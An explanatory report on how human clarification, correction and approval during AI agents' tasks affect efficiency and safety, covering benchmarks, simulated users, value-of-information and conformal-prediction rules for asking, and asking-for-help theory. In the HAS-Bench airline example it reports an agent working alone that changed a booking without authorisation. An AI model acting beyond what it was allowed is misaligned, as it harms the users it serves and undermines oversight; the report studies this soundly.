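# Human feedback during AI agents' tasks and its effects on efficiency and safety

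## How people take part in an agent's work

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, files or code. In current systems, a language model chooses the steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a cycle in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs to check something with a person. Each act is a tool call, a request for another program to do something, such as open a spreadsheet or send a message. While the agent works, a person can answer questions, correct the work, or forbid a step. This input can change how quickly and how well the agent finishes, and how much damage it can do along the way.

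*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) formally defines an agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its steps, as an ordered list of every state, action and result from the first round to the last. At round $t$ the agent has a state $s_t$, which contains the task, its past actions and everything it has observed. It then calls a tool or gives its final answer, and the environment returns a result, which becomes part of the next state. Human input matters because the state leaves out facts that only a person knows, and the agent can only guess at them until that person passes them on.

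### A report with a missing detail

Suppose a manager tells an agent to prepare the third-quarter report and email it to the company's clients, but doesn't say whether to use the fiscal or calendar quarter. The company's fiscal year begins in February, so its third fiscal quarter runs from August to October, while the third calendar quarter runs from July to September. The agent has monthly sales figures, last year's template and a mailing list, and nobody can recall the email once the agent sends it.

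This task is underspecified, meaning that its instructions omit something the agent needs to do it correctly. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test set at the company Scale AI by removing details from complete instructions. They sort the missing details into four kinds, which are the goal (what should the report contain?), a constraint (which months?), an input (which sales database?) and the context (who counts as a client?). They distinguish underspecification from semantic ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings and each leads to a complete answer. The quarter example falls somewhere between the two, since either reading yields a complete report but only one yields the report the manager wanted.

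Pu and colleagues judge how serious a gap is by running agents on the incomplete task several times, rather than by the task's wording. If every run fails, the gap is "outcome-critical"; if some runs succeed and the end results differ, it is "divergent"; if the agents reliably fill the gap themselves, it is "benign". The gap in "third quarter" would probably count as divergent, because some runs would pick the right months by luck. It is also easy to miss, because the phrase looks like a complete instruction. In Pu and colleagues' trials, vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, whereas a detail that was absent altogether could be easier to notice.

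### Clarification, correction and control

The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides what people contribute into information, feedback and control. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns this division into a benchmark of 397 tasks and draws it more sharply: clarification acts on the agent's input, feedback on its output, and control on its actions. This report uses "correction" for HAS-Bench's "feedback", because "feedback" also commonly means the ratings that developers use to train models.

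Either side can start each kind of input.

| Kind | Acts on | The agent starts it | The person starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The information the agent has | It asks whether the manager means fiscal or calendar quarters | The manager mentions, unasked, that the fiscal year begins in February |
| Correction | What the agent has produced | It shows a draft and asks for comments | The manager opens the draft and asks for a shorter summary |
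| Control | What the agent may do | It asks for permission to email the clients | The manager blocks the email, or sends it personally |

Wu and colleagues classify a message by its effect, not its wording, and apply their tests in a fixed order. A message is control if it determines whether, how or by whom an action happens. Otherwise, it is correction if it judges or changes existing work, and clarification if it only supplies or requests information. "Do not send that message" is control when an email is waiting to go out, and a complaint that the draft is too informal is correction. Asking the manager which account to use is clarification, but asking the manager to log in is control, since a person then carries out the step. Timing can also change the category. "We use fiscal quarters" is clarification if it arrives before the agent has added anything up, but correction if it is a complaint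 about a finished table, when the agent has work to redo.

An agent asks a person a question by making a tool call. In HAS-Bench, this call pauses the agent's run while the surrounding software passes the request to the right person, records the reply and writes it into the agent's memory. The run then resumes, and every later step can draw on the reply. An agent without such a tool cannot ask, even when it is clearly missing information.

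Both agents and people start these exchanges. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million completed turns and half a million human interruptions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), to request credentials or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Another 5% of interruptions changed the requirements partway through. Because Claude did the sorting and nearly all of this was software work, the exact shares may not apply to other jobs. The largest category of interruptions also combines clarification and correction, and real messages often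 do both at once.

### Five levels of involvement

The three kinds describe what a person contributes, and a separate scale describes how much. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, devised a five-level Human Agency Scale for a survey of 1,500 US workers. HAS-Bench uses the same five steps under the labels A1 to A5. With the quarterly report they look like this:

- **A1, full automation:** the agent chooses the quarter, writes the report and emails it with no human involvement.
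- **A2, minimal human input:** the agent works alone but checks at a few key points, perhaps only before the email.
- **A3, equal partnership:** the agent and the manager go back and forth over the period, the draft and the sending.
- **A4, agent-assisted:** the manager leads and volunteers directions, while the agent still does much of the work.
- **A5, human-driven:** the manager works on the report throughout, and the agent drafts or looks things up on request.

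Shao and colleagues treat the first two levels as automation and the other three as augmentation, in which the technology adds to what a person does. They do not consider higher levels inherently better, because different tasks suit different levels. In 45.2% of the 104 occupations, the workers they surveyed most commonly wanted equal partnership, the middle level.

The two works use the scale slightly differently. For Shao and colleagues, a level describes how much human involvement a task needs to go well, while Wu and colleagues treat it as a setting that an experimenter can switch. At A1, Wu and colleagues' software removes the tools for asking. At A3, all three kinds of input are available, but the simulated person mostly waits for the agent to ask. At A4, that person also volunteers information, so comparing A3 with A4 largely tests whether it matters who starts the exchange.

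### Input during a task and ratings for training

Developers also collect human judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who preferred one sample report to another last year may have shaped how the agent writes, but knows nothing about this company's fiscal year. Input during a task changes the trajectory in progress. Zou and colleagues also separate feedback before, during and after a task, and note that feedback after completion has no effect on the finished task. They put critiques of a plan in the setup phase, which is debatable because an agent that has written a plan has already started work, and a person who changes the plan is correcting something the agent produced.

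### Measuring efficiency

Efficiency is the agent's success relative to the effort that it and the people around it put in. Success depends on the final state of the world, not on what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports booking a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the quarterly report, success means that the right clients received the right figures.

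Agents vary from run to run, so researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. From $n$ runs with $c$ successes, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs drawn at random from the $n$ all failed. With three successes in ten runs, pass@3 is $1 - 35/120$, or about 71%.

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, can make an agent that guesses look reliable. An agent that chooses randomly between fiscal and calendar quarters but does everything else perfectly succeeds half the time, yet its pass@3 is 87.5%, because at least one of three guesses is usually right. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, and for the same agent pass^3 is 12.5%. Pass@k is suitable when someone can review several attempts and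 keep the best, but not when each attempt has immediate consequences, such as sending an email to clients. Pu and colleagues report pass@3, while Wu and colleagues report pass@1 from a single run per task, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

Wasted actions are steps that contribute nothing to the final result. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) scores a trajectory by how much unnecessary evidence the agent collected, with 1 meaning no waste. Wasted actions also include work that the agent must throw away. If it builds twelve tables by calendar quarter when the manager wanted fiscal quarters, most of that work is wasted.

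The burden on the people who help an agent is harder to measure. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, complain that evaluations concentrate on the agent's accuracy and often ignore this burden. Pu and colleagues note that a question interrupts the person and delays the work until the reply comes, and that too many questions reduce trust. Researchers can easily collect only cruder measures. HAS-Bench records turns, tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and the share of steps that a human takes. Anthropic counts interventions per session, which fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among its own staff between August and December 2025. Minutes of human time would be a better measure, because these counts don't distinguish a one-word "yes" from a careful reading of a thirty-page draft.

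### Simulated users

In many of these experiments, a language model plays the person and answers the agent as a simulated user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) explains that recruiting real users for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. In Pu and colleagues' set-up, the simulator has the deleted detail, answers questions about it, and tells the agent to use its best judgment on everything else. A simulated manager would reply "fiscal" at once, but a real one might be in a meeting or give a vague answer such as "same as last time".

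Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users differ from real ones. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and compared them with 31 simulators working with the same agent. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information up front, showed little real uncertainty and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when people were compared with one another.

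The error from simulating users varies in size, so one cannot simply subtract it. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the model behind the simulated user moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Their simulators overstated performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. When a benefit from asking questions appears only with simulated users, it is decent evidence that the agent can use a good answer but weaker evidence that a busy person will give one.

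### Measuring safety, and where the two aims meet

Safety here concerns actions that are unauthorised (the agent had no permission to take them), harmful (they damage someone's interests) or irreversible (they cannot be undone). These categories overlap. If the agent emails a correct report before anyone approves it, the action is unauthorised and irreversible but may hurt nobody. An email the manager has approved can still do harm if the report has the wrong quarter in it.

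HAS-Bench checks whether the final state breaks a safety rule and also inspects every action along the way. An agent that opens a payroll file without permission and closes it again could pass the first check and fail the second. Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher, because one task might take a hundred harmless calls and end with an irreversible one.

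A single question can serve both efficiency and safety. If the agent asks about the quarter at the start, answering takes the manager a few seconds, the agent avoids building the wrong tables, and the clients do not receive wrong figures. Wu and colleagues give a similar example of an airline rebooking. Working alone, the agent kept the passenger in the wrong cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. When it worked as an equal partner, it asked and got both right. With the person leading, it also got both right but took 50% more turns.

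Efficiency and safety conflict when the agent is ready to email the report. If the report is correct, an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one specific action, adds nothing to task success and may delay the report by an afternoon. On efficiency alone, the agent should send it without asking. The reason for the prompt is that the report will be wrong in some runs, and the agent may not be able to tell which. The manager can also give up safety for efficiency without much thought, by replying "fiscal, and send it when you're done", which settles which figures to use but removes the last check on them.

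More prompts do not always make an agent safer. An agent that asked before opening each file would use up the manager's morning, and Anthropic notes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, which is known as approval fatigue. The manager might then overlook the request to email the clients, because it would come after dozens of trivial requests and look much like them.

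## Rules for deciding whether to ask

An agent unsure what "third quarter" means can choose an interpretation and continue, ask the manager, or leave the report alone. Researchers were studying this choice long before language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, lists twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. Under two of them, software should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting while it is unsure what the user wants, and should ask about important uncertainties while taking into account that needless questions bother people.

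### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. To choose among the three, Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. If $u(A,G)$ is the utility of acting when the user has the goal, and $u(A,\neg G)$ the utility of acting when the user does not, the expected utility of acting is

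$$eu(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G).$$

The expected utilities of asking and of doing nothing have the same form, each with its own pair of numbers, and the software takes whichever option comes out highest. Here are some made-up utilities:

| | The user wants a meeting | The user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing when $p$ is below 31%, ask when it is between 31% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%. The two thresholds depend on the utilities. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting rises. Someone in a rush loses more when the software fails to help, so the threshold falls. LookOut also let users set the thresholds directly, but Horvitz points out that anyone who picks a threshold implicitly assumes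 some set of utilities.

The software could also do part of the job. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An agent with the quarterly report could similarly start on the parts that are the same under both readings.

### The value of an answer

In Horvitz's scheme, someone has to supply the utility of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates it from what the agent could do with the answer, using a method that decision theorists developed in the 1960s.

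Let $\theta$ stand for what the user really wants, which the agent cannot observe. The agent's belief $b(\theta)$ gives a probability to each possibility, and $U(\theta,a)$ is the utility of action $a$ if the user wants $\theta$. An agent that acts now picks the action with the highest expected utility, so acting now is worth

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

Suppose the agent asks a question $q$ instead. Each possible answer $y$ would change its belief from $b$ to some new belief $b_y$, and perhaps change the best action too. The agent does not know which answer will come, so it averages over them, weighting each by its probability:

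$$V_{\text{post}}(b,q) = \sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y).$$

The value of information is the expected gain from learning the answer to a question $q$ before acting, $\text{VoI}(q) = V_{\text{post}}(b,q) - V(b)$. Asking takes some of the user's time and attention, $c$. The agent finds the question with the largest $\text{VoI}(q) - c$, asks it if that number is positive, and otherwise acts.

Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the manager means fiscal quarters, and that the right report is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Acting now has an expected value of 7. A perfectly reliable answer would always lead to the right report, raising the expected value by 3, to 10.

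Now suppose the manager is in a hurry and answers correctly only 90% of the time. The manager says "fiscal" with probability $0.7\times0.9 + 0.3\times0.1 = 0.66$, and the agent's belief in fiscal quarters rises to $0.63/0.66$, or about 95%. The manager says "calendar" with probability 0.34, and the agent's belief in calendar quarters rises to $0.27/0.34$, or about 79%. The agent should follow the answer in both cases, which makes the report right 90% of the time, so the answer adds 2. If the manager is only 70% reliable, the answer "calendar" brings the agent to 50/50, which gives it no reason to prefer calendar quarters. Neither answer can then improve the agent's choice, so the question is worth nothing.

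| Case | Acting now | After the answer | Gain | Gain minus a cost of 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report worth 10, perfect answer | 7 | 10 | 3 | 2 | Ask |
| Report worth 10, 90% reliable answer | 7 | 9 | 2 | 1 | Ask |
| Report worth 10, 70% reliable answer | 7 | 7 | 0 | −1 | Act |
| Report worth 1, perfect answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | Act |

A wrong report may also do damage. If sending clients the wrong figures is worth −40, then sending the agent's best guess is worth $0.7\times10 - 0.3\times40 = -5$, so the agent should send nothing, which is worth 0. A perfect answer now adds 10, and a 90% reliable one adds 5.1. After hearing "fiscal", the agent should send the report. After hearing "calendar", it should still send nothing, because a 21% chance of being wrong is slightly too high. Reliability matters more when a wrong report does damage. Going from a perfect answer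 to a 90% reliable one then removes about half of the question's value, compared with a third when a wrong report is harmless.

### Putting the rule into a program

A real agent has no table of probabilities to consult. Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate them, in a loop:

1. The model writes a few candidate questions (five in the guessing games described below), each with a short list of possible answers.
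2. It estimates how likely each answer is, and what it would believe after hearing it.
3. The program calculates the value of each question and subtracts the cost of asking.
4. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it, updates its belief with the real answer and starts again. Otherwise, or when it reaches a cap on questions, it acts.

The researchers tested this with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks were to guess one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 diseases, predict which of three flights a user would choose, and buy a product from a request with details missing. A correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. The researchers set the penalty for each question themselves, usually at 0.01 or 0.05, so the tests do not measure any real person's effort.

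The value-of-information method was compared with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. On the two guessing games combined, at a cost of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent with GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. A fixed schedule of 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis scored slightly higher, at 14.40, since asking many questions is hard to beat when the cost is so low. At a cost of 0.05, the same schedule dropped to 6.00, while the value-of-information agent scored 9.07 and the best fixed schedule 8.30. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to find a new schedule each time the cost changes.

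Dong and colleagues count 18 of 20 settings in which their method matches or beats the best rival. Their tables show five shortfalls, although the two in the shopping task are tiny. The largest came when Gemini played the guessing games with higher penalties for each question. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent using this method asks only when it expects to gain, so if its beliefs are sound, it should not do worse on average than if it had acted immediately. The negative score suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

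The formula also counts only the benefit of the next question. Suppose all 100 animals in the animal game are equally likely and a correct guess is worth 1. A blind guess is right 1% of the time, and one yes-or-no answer raises that to 2% at best, so the first question is worth at most 0.01. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent should therefore guess immediately under the formula, even though seven good questions would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35. The GPT-4.1 agent asked about 11 questions per animal at that penalty. In one published game it valued its first question at 0.26, so it seems to have played well partly because it overestimated the value of its questions.

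### Why a confidence threshold ignores stakes

Many agents use a simpler rule: ask whenever confidence is below some fixed level, such as 90%. To see what this leaves out, take the report again and let the right version be worth $R$. With confidence $p$ in its best guess, the agent gains $(1-p)R$ from a perfect answer, so it should ask when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{R}.$$

If asking the manager carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 90% for a report worth 10, or below 99% for one worth 100. For a report worth 1, the threshold is zero, so the agent should never ask. An agent with a fixed 90% threshold would ask unnecessarily about the report worth 1 and take too much risk with the one worth 100.

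Two games from Dong and colleagues show that an agent with a fixed confidence threshold can ask too many questions or too few. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, 55% confident, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The agent with a 90% threshold continued to question 17 and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in irritable bowel syndrome, and was wrong. The value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation. The two games were hand-picked, but the arithmetic above suggests that the pattern is general.

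A developer can tune the threshold for each task. In Dong and colleagues' tests with Gemini, the best competing method was a 90% threshold when the penalty per question was 0.01, five fixed questions at 0.05, a 50% threshold at 0.10 and no questions at 0.20. Such tuning is feasible for an agent that does one job, but much less so for a general assistant whose next task could be anything.

### Information gain

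Other methods choose questions by how much they reduce the agent's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the agent is certain and highest when every possibility is equally likely. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write the expected information gain of a question $Q$ as

$$I(G;A\mid Q,x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(G\mid x) - H(G\mid x,Q,A)\big],$$

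where $G$ is the user's goal, $x$ the conversation so far, $A$ the answer and $H$ the entropy.

Information gain differs from value of information because it ignores utilities. In the report example, the agent starts with 0.88 bits of entropy, and a perfect answer removes all of it whether the report is worth 10 or 1. An answer that is 70% reliable removes 0.10 bits, although it cannot improve the agent's choice. Information gain can even favour a pointless question. If the company's template already fixes the chart colours, but the manager is equally likely to prefer blue or green, asking about the colour still gains a full bit, more than asking about the quarter. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, and note that information gain also ignores differences in the cost of questions.

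*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no positive information value if its answer would not change the agent's belief, its authorisation, or the value of anything it could do next. Authorisation matters because the manager's permission to send the email can be valuable even if the agent learns nothing new about the report.

The two approaches can be closer in practice than their formulas suggest. Deng and colleagues cannot calculate the gain over every possible goal, so they train a separate model to ask questions and reward it when an exchange makes the user's true goal more probable. The goal comes from the benchmark and describes only the task, so a question about chart colours would earn little reward. However, the reward weights every part of the goal equally, regardless of how much depends on it, and does not penalise asking. On τ-bench, with simulated users,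 the trained model raised success by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps per task. In a smaller comparison, success rose from 15.4% to 17.8% with this reward, but fell to 13.2% when the reward was a language model's judgement of how good each question looked. It at least seems better to reward questions for how their answers change the agent's beliefs than for sounding sensible.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their own value-of-information method, REVOIR, against information gain and several other approaches, and report more success with fewer questions. In household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. Language models played the users here too, but the agent's model of the user was different from the one that produced the answers, so the agent could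 not predict the answers perfectly.

REVOIR also covers the case where the agent acts first and the person corrects it. Suppose the manager will read the draft anyway, and a correction, including the rework, subtracts 2 from the value. Drafting with fiscal quarters is then worth $10 - 0.3\times2 = 9.4$, slightly more than the $10 - 1 = 9$ from asking first. If the agent emails the report straight to the clients, no correction can help, and asking first is better by 2. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering tests, the method often calculated no advantage to asking when users could easily correct a wrong answer. All these examples hold the value of an answer constant, but it can change as the work proceeds. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) set out to measure that change.

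### KnowNo and conformal prediction

The rules so far work well only if the agent's probabilities are roughly right. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) accept that a model's confidence may be badly off and use practice tasks to measure how far off it is. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a confidence score. KnowNo keeps every option whose score is high enough. The robot carries out the option if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if several do.

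The practice tasks determine what counts as high enough. People label the right option in each of $N$ calibration tasks, and the program gives each task a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in that right option. A high score means that the model put little confidence in the truth. If the user will accept an error rate of $\epsilon$, the cutoff is the score in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

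when the scores run from smallest to largest. With 19 calibration tasks and a 10% error allowance, this is $20\times0.9 = 18$, so the cutoff is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. Confidences of 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one lead to a question. With 0.8 for the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead.

The 18th smallest score works as the cutoff because the new task comes from the same source as the 19 practice tasks. Its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and in 18 of them it is no higher than the cutoff, so the robot's shortlist contains the right option at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model produces longer shortlists, so the robot asks more often. The method needs at least nine practice tasks.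 With eight, the cutoff would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask.

Ren and colleagues prove that for a task with a single decision, the robot succeeds at least $1-\epsilon$ of the time, because it fails only when the right option is missing from the shortlist. For a task with several steps, they score each practice run by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step and use the resulting cutoff at every step. They prove that the same guarantee then applies to the whole run. They also show that the shortlists are as short as possible on average, but only if the model's confidences match the true probabilities.

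The guarantee holds only if practice tasks and new tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a very different one. The person must also answer faithfully, the text given to the model must describe the scene correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the steps it chooses. The basic 90% figure is an average over all possible calibration sets. With only 19 tasks, about one set in a hundred would leave the true rate at roughly 70% or lower. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 tasks and a stricter cutoff, so that the target holds for 99% of calibration sets.

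The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so if metal bowls are rare, a robot could meet its 90% target while putting every metal bowl in the microwave. KnowNo counts a fire and a misplaced apple as one failure each, so, like any confidence threshold, it doesn't account for how much harm a failure causes. A user could set a smaller error allowance for dangerous tasks, but would need to calibrate on those tasks separately.

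In the experiments, which used language models from 2023 or earlier, success rates came close to the targets. A robot arm sorting toy food with Google's PaLM 2-L completed 74% of its tasks against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of its steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method based on raw confidence needed help at 72% of steps to reach the same planning success rate. In a kitchen task, replacing PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5 raised the rate of asking from 67% to 86%, and the robot's plans still met the target. GPT-3.5 tended to favour certain answer letters regardless of the options they stood for. These rates would be too high for many jobs, but a better model should ask less often because it would put more confidence in the right option.

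### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

Even a 1% failure rate is too high if a failure is irreparable and the agent acts thousands of times. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when an agent can learn to avoid such failures by asking a mentor, while needing the mentor less and less.

In their model, the agent faces $T$ situations in a row. Each time, it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$. The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of these probabilities, and the agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own:

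$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the situation, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy and $y_t$ the agent's action. Success means that both the regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero as $T$ grows. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was, so it learns only from the mentor. To learn anything about new situations, it has to rely on an assumption called local generalisation: copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again. Formally, the extra risk is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the situations.

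Their Theorem 4.1 shows that, without further assumptions, any agent whose rate of asking approaches zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each. For example, take a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 30,000 sections, with $L=1$. The agent has to guess in nearly all the sections and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 120,000, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

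The mentor in that proof follows no learnable pattern. The paper's positive results, Theorems 5.1 to 5.3, apply when the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn. A family with finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how hard it is to learn when an adversary picks the situations, is simple enough. Finite VC dimension, a looser measure of complexity, is also sufficient if the situations are not too concentrated in a few places.

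The algorithm that achieves this keeps a collection of candidate policies, occasionally asks the mentor what to do at random, and gives more weight to the candidates that match the answers. Before taking the action that its chosen policy recommends, it checks whether the mentor has already shown that action in a nearby situation, and asks if not. Learning from the answers limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

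Theorem 5.1 gives bounds for any setting of what counts as "nearby". Theorem 5.2 covers one such setting, with two possible actions and situations described by $n$ numbers. The regret then shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows roughly like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Theorem 5.3 gives the same bound on regret when damage adds up over time instead of ending everything at once. An extension covers more than two actions. So an agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as its mentor while asking in a slowly shrinking share of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, it would ask about 100,000 questions in a million rounds if one number describes the situation, and about 720,000 if ten do. Describing the situation of an agent that works with emails and files would take far more than ten numbers.

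An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful, and the 2024 work left open whether it could also earn a high reward in a world where its actions have permanent effects and nobody resets it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under similar assumptions. Without help, the agent has no reliable way to do this, because an untried action might lead to permanent success or permanent disaster and the agent cannot tell which. Theorem 10 shows that when the agent has a mentor, its average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor approaches zero, and so does its rate of asking for help.

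Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. In complex situations, the number of questions it asks grows only slightly more slowly than the number of rounds, although they expect starting with some existing data would help a lot. The algorithm also needs to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method can do. The theorems are still useful because they show that, to ask rarely and stay safe, an agent needs a way to tell when its experience no longer applies.

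### Probabilities, costs and answers

All these rules need information that agents often lack, most basically accurate probabilities. Suppose the agent believes it is 95% likely that the manager means fiscal quarters, when the evidence supports only 70%. It calculates that a perfect answer would add 0.5, less than the 1 it would lose by asking, so it acts without asking and averages 7 instead of 9. The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. An agent that should be 95% sure but believes the odds are 50/50 asks needlessly and gets 9 instead of an average of 9.5. Dong and colleagues found their models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where a mistake counted ten times as much.

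An agent may also fail to notice that a second reading exists. It then gives fiscal quarters a probability of 100%, so asking has zero value under both value of information and information gain. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases often lead agents to confident wrong assumptions, which suggests that this is common. KnowNo's extra option for anything not listed partly helps, because people can calibrate it on tasks where the model missed the right answer. However, labelling 400 multi-step examples for calibration took Ren and colleagues about four hours.

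It is also hard to know how large a penalty to put on asking. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, though the tenth interruption of the morning is probably worse than the first. When one person supervises several agents, the right penalty also depends on which other agents are waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* and prove that no rule that considers each agent separately can be optimal, because answering one agent delays the others.

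In their model, an agent can also search for the answer itself. Suppose there is a 60% chance that last year's files show which quarter the company uses, and each search finds an existing record half the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, so eventually it makes more sense to ask. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking earlier, since the person can reply while it works. Wang and colleagues developed a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and reduced costs by 18–31% compared with three common rules. But they gave the policy the correct probabilities and costs, and assumed that every answer was right.

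Most of the other work also relies on the person's answers being good. KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the person always picks the right option when it is on the list, and Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, however good or bad the mentor is. A value-of-information calculation can account for unreliable answers, as in the 90% and 70% cases above, but only if the agent knows how unreliable they are. Real people sometimes answer wrongly or not at all. If the manager's answers are right 60% of the time and the agent trusts them completely, it gets 5 on average (6 minus 1 for the question), when it could have had 7 by not asking.

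## When an answer is most useful

The manager's answer, "fiscal," is more useful before the agent has built the tables than after. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Anmol Gulati and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful by giving agents the same missing fact at different points in a task and recording how often they still succeeded.

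### The commitment model

Gulati and colleagues start from the idea that an answer loses value as more finished actions depend on the missing fact. For a fact of kind $d$, they call the fraction of actions that depend on it by time $t$ the commitment, $C_d(t)$, and write

$$\text{VoI}_d(t) \le \text{VoI}_d(0)\,\big(1 - C_d(t)\big).$$

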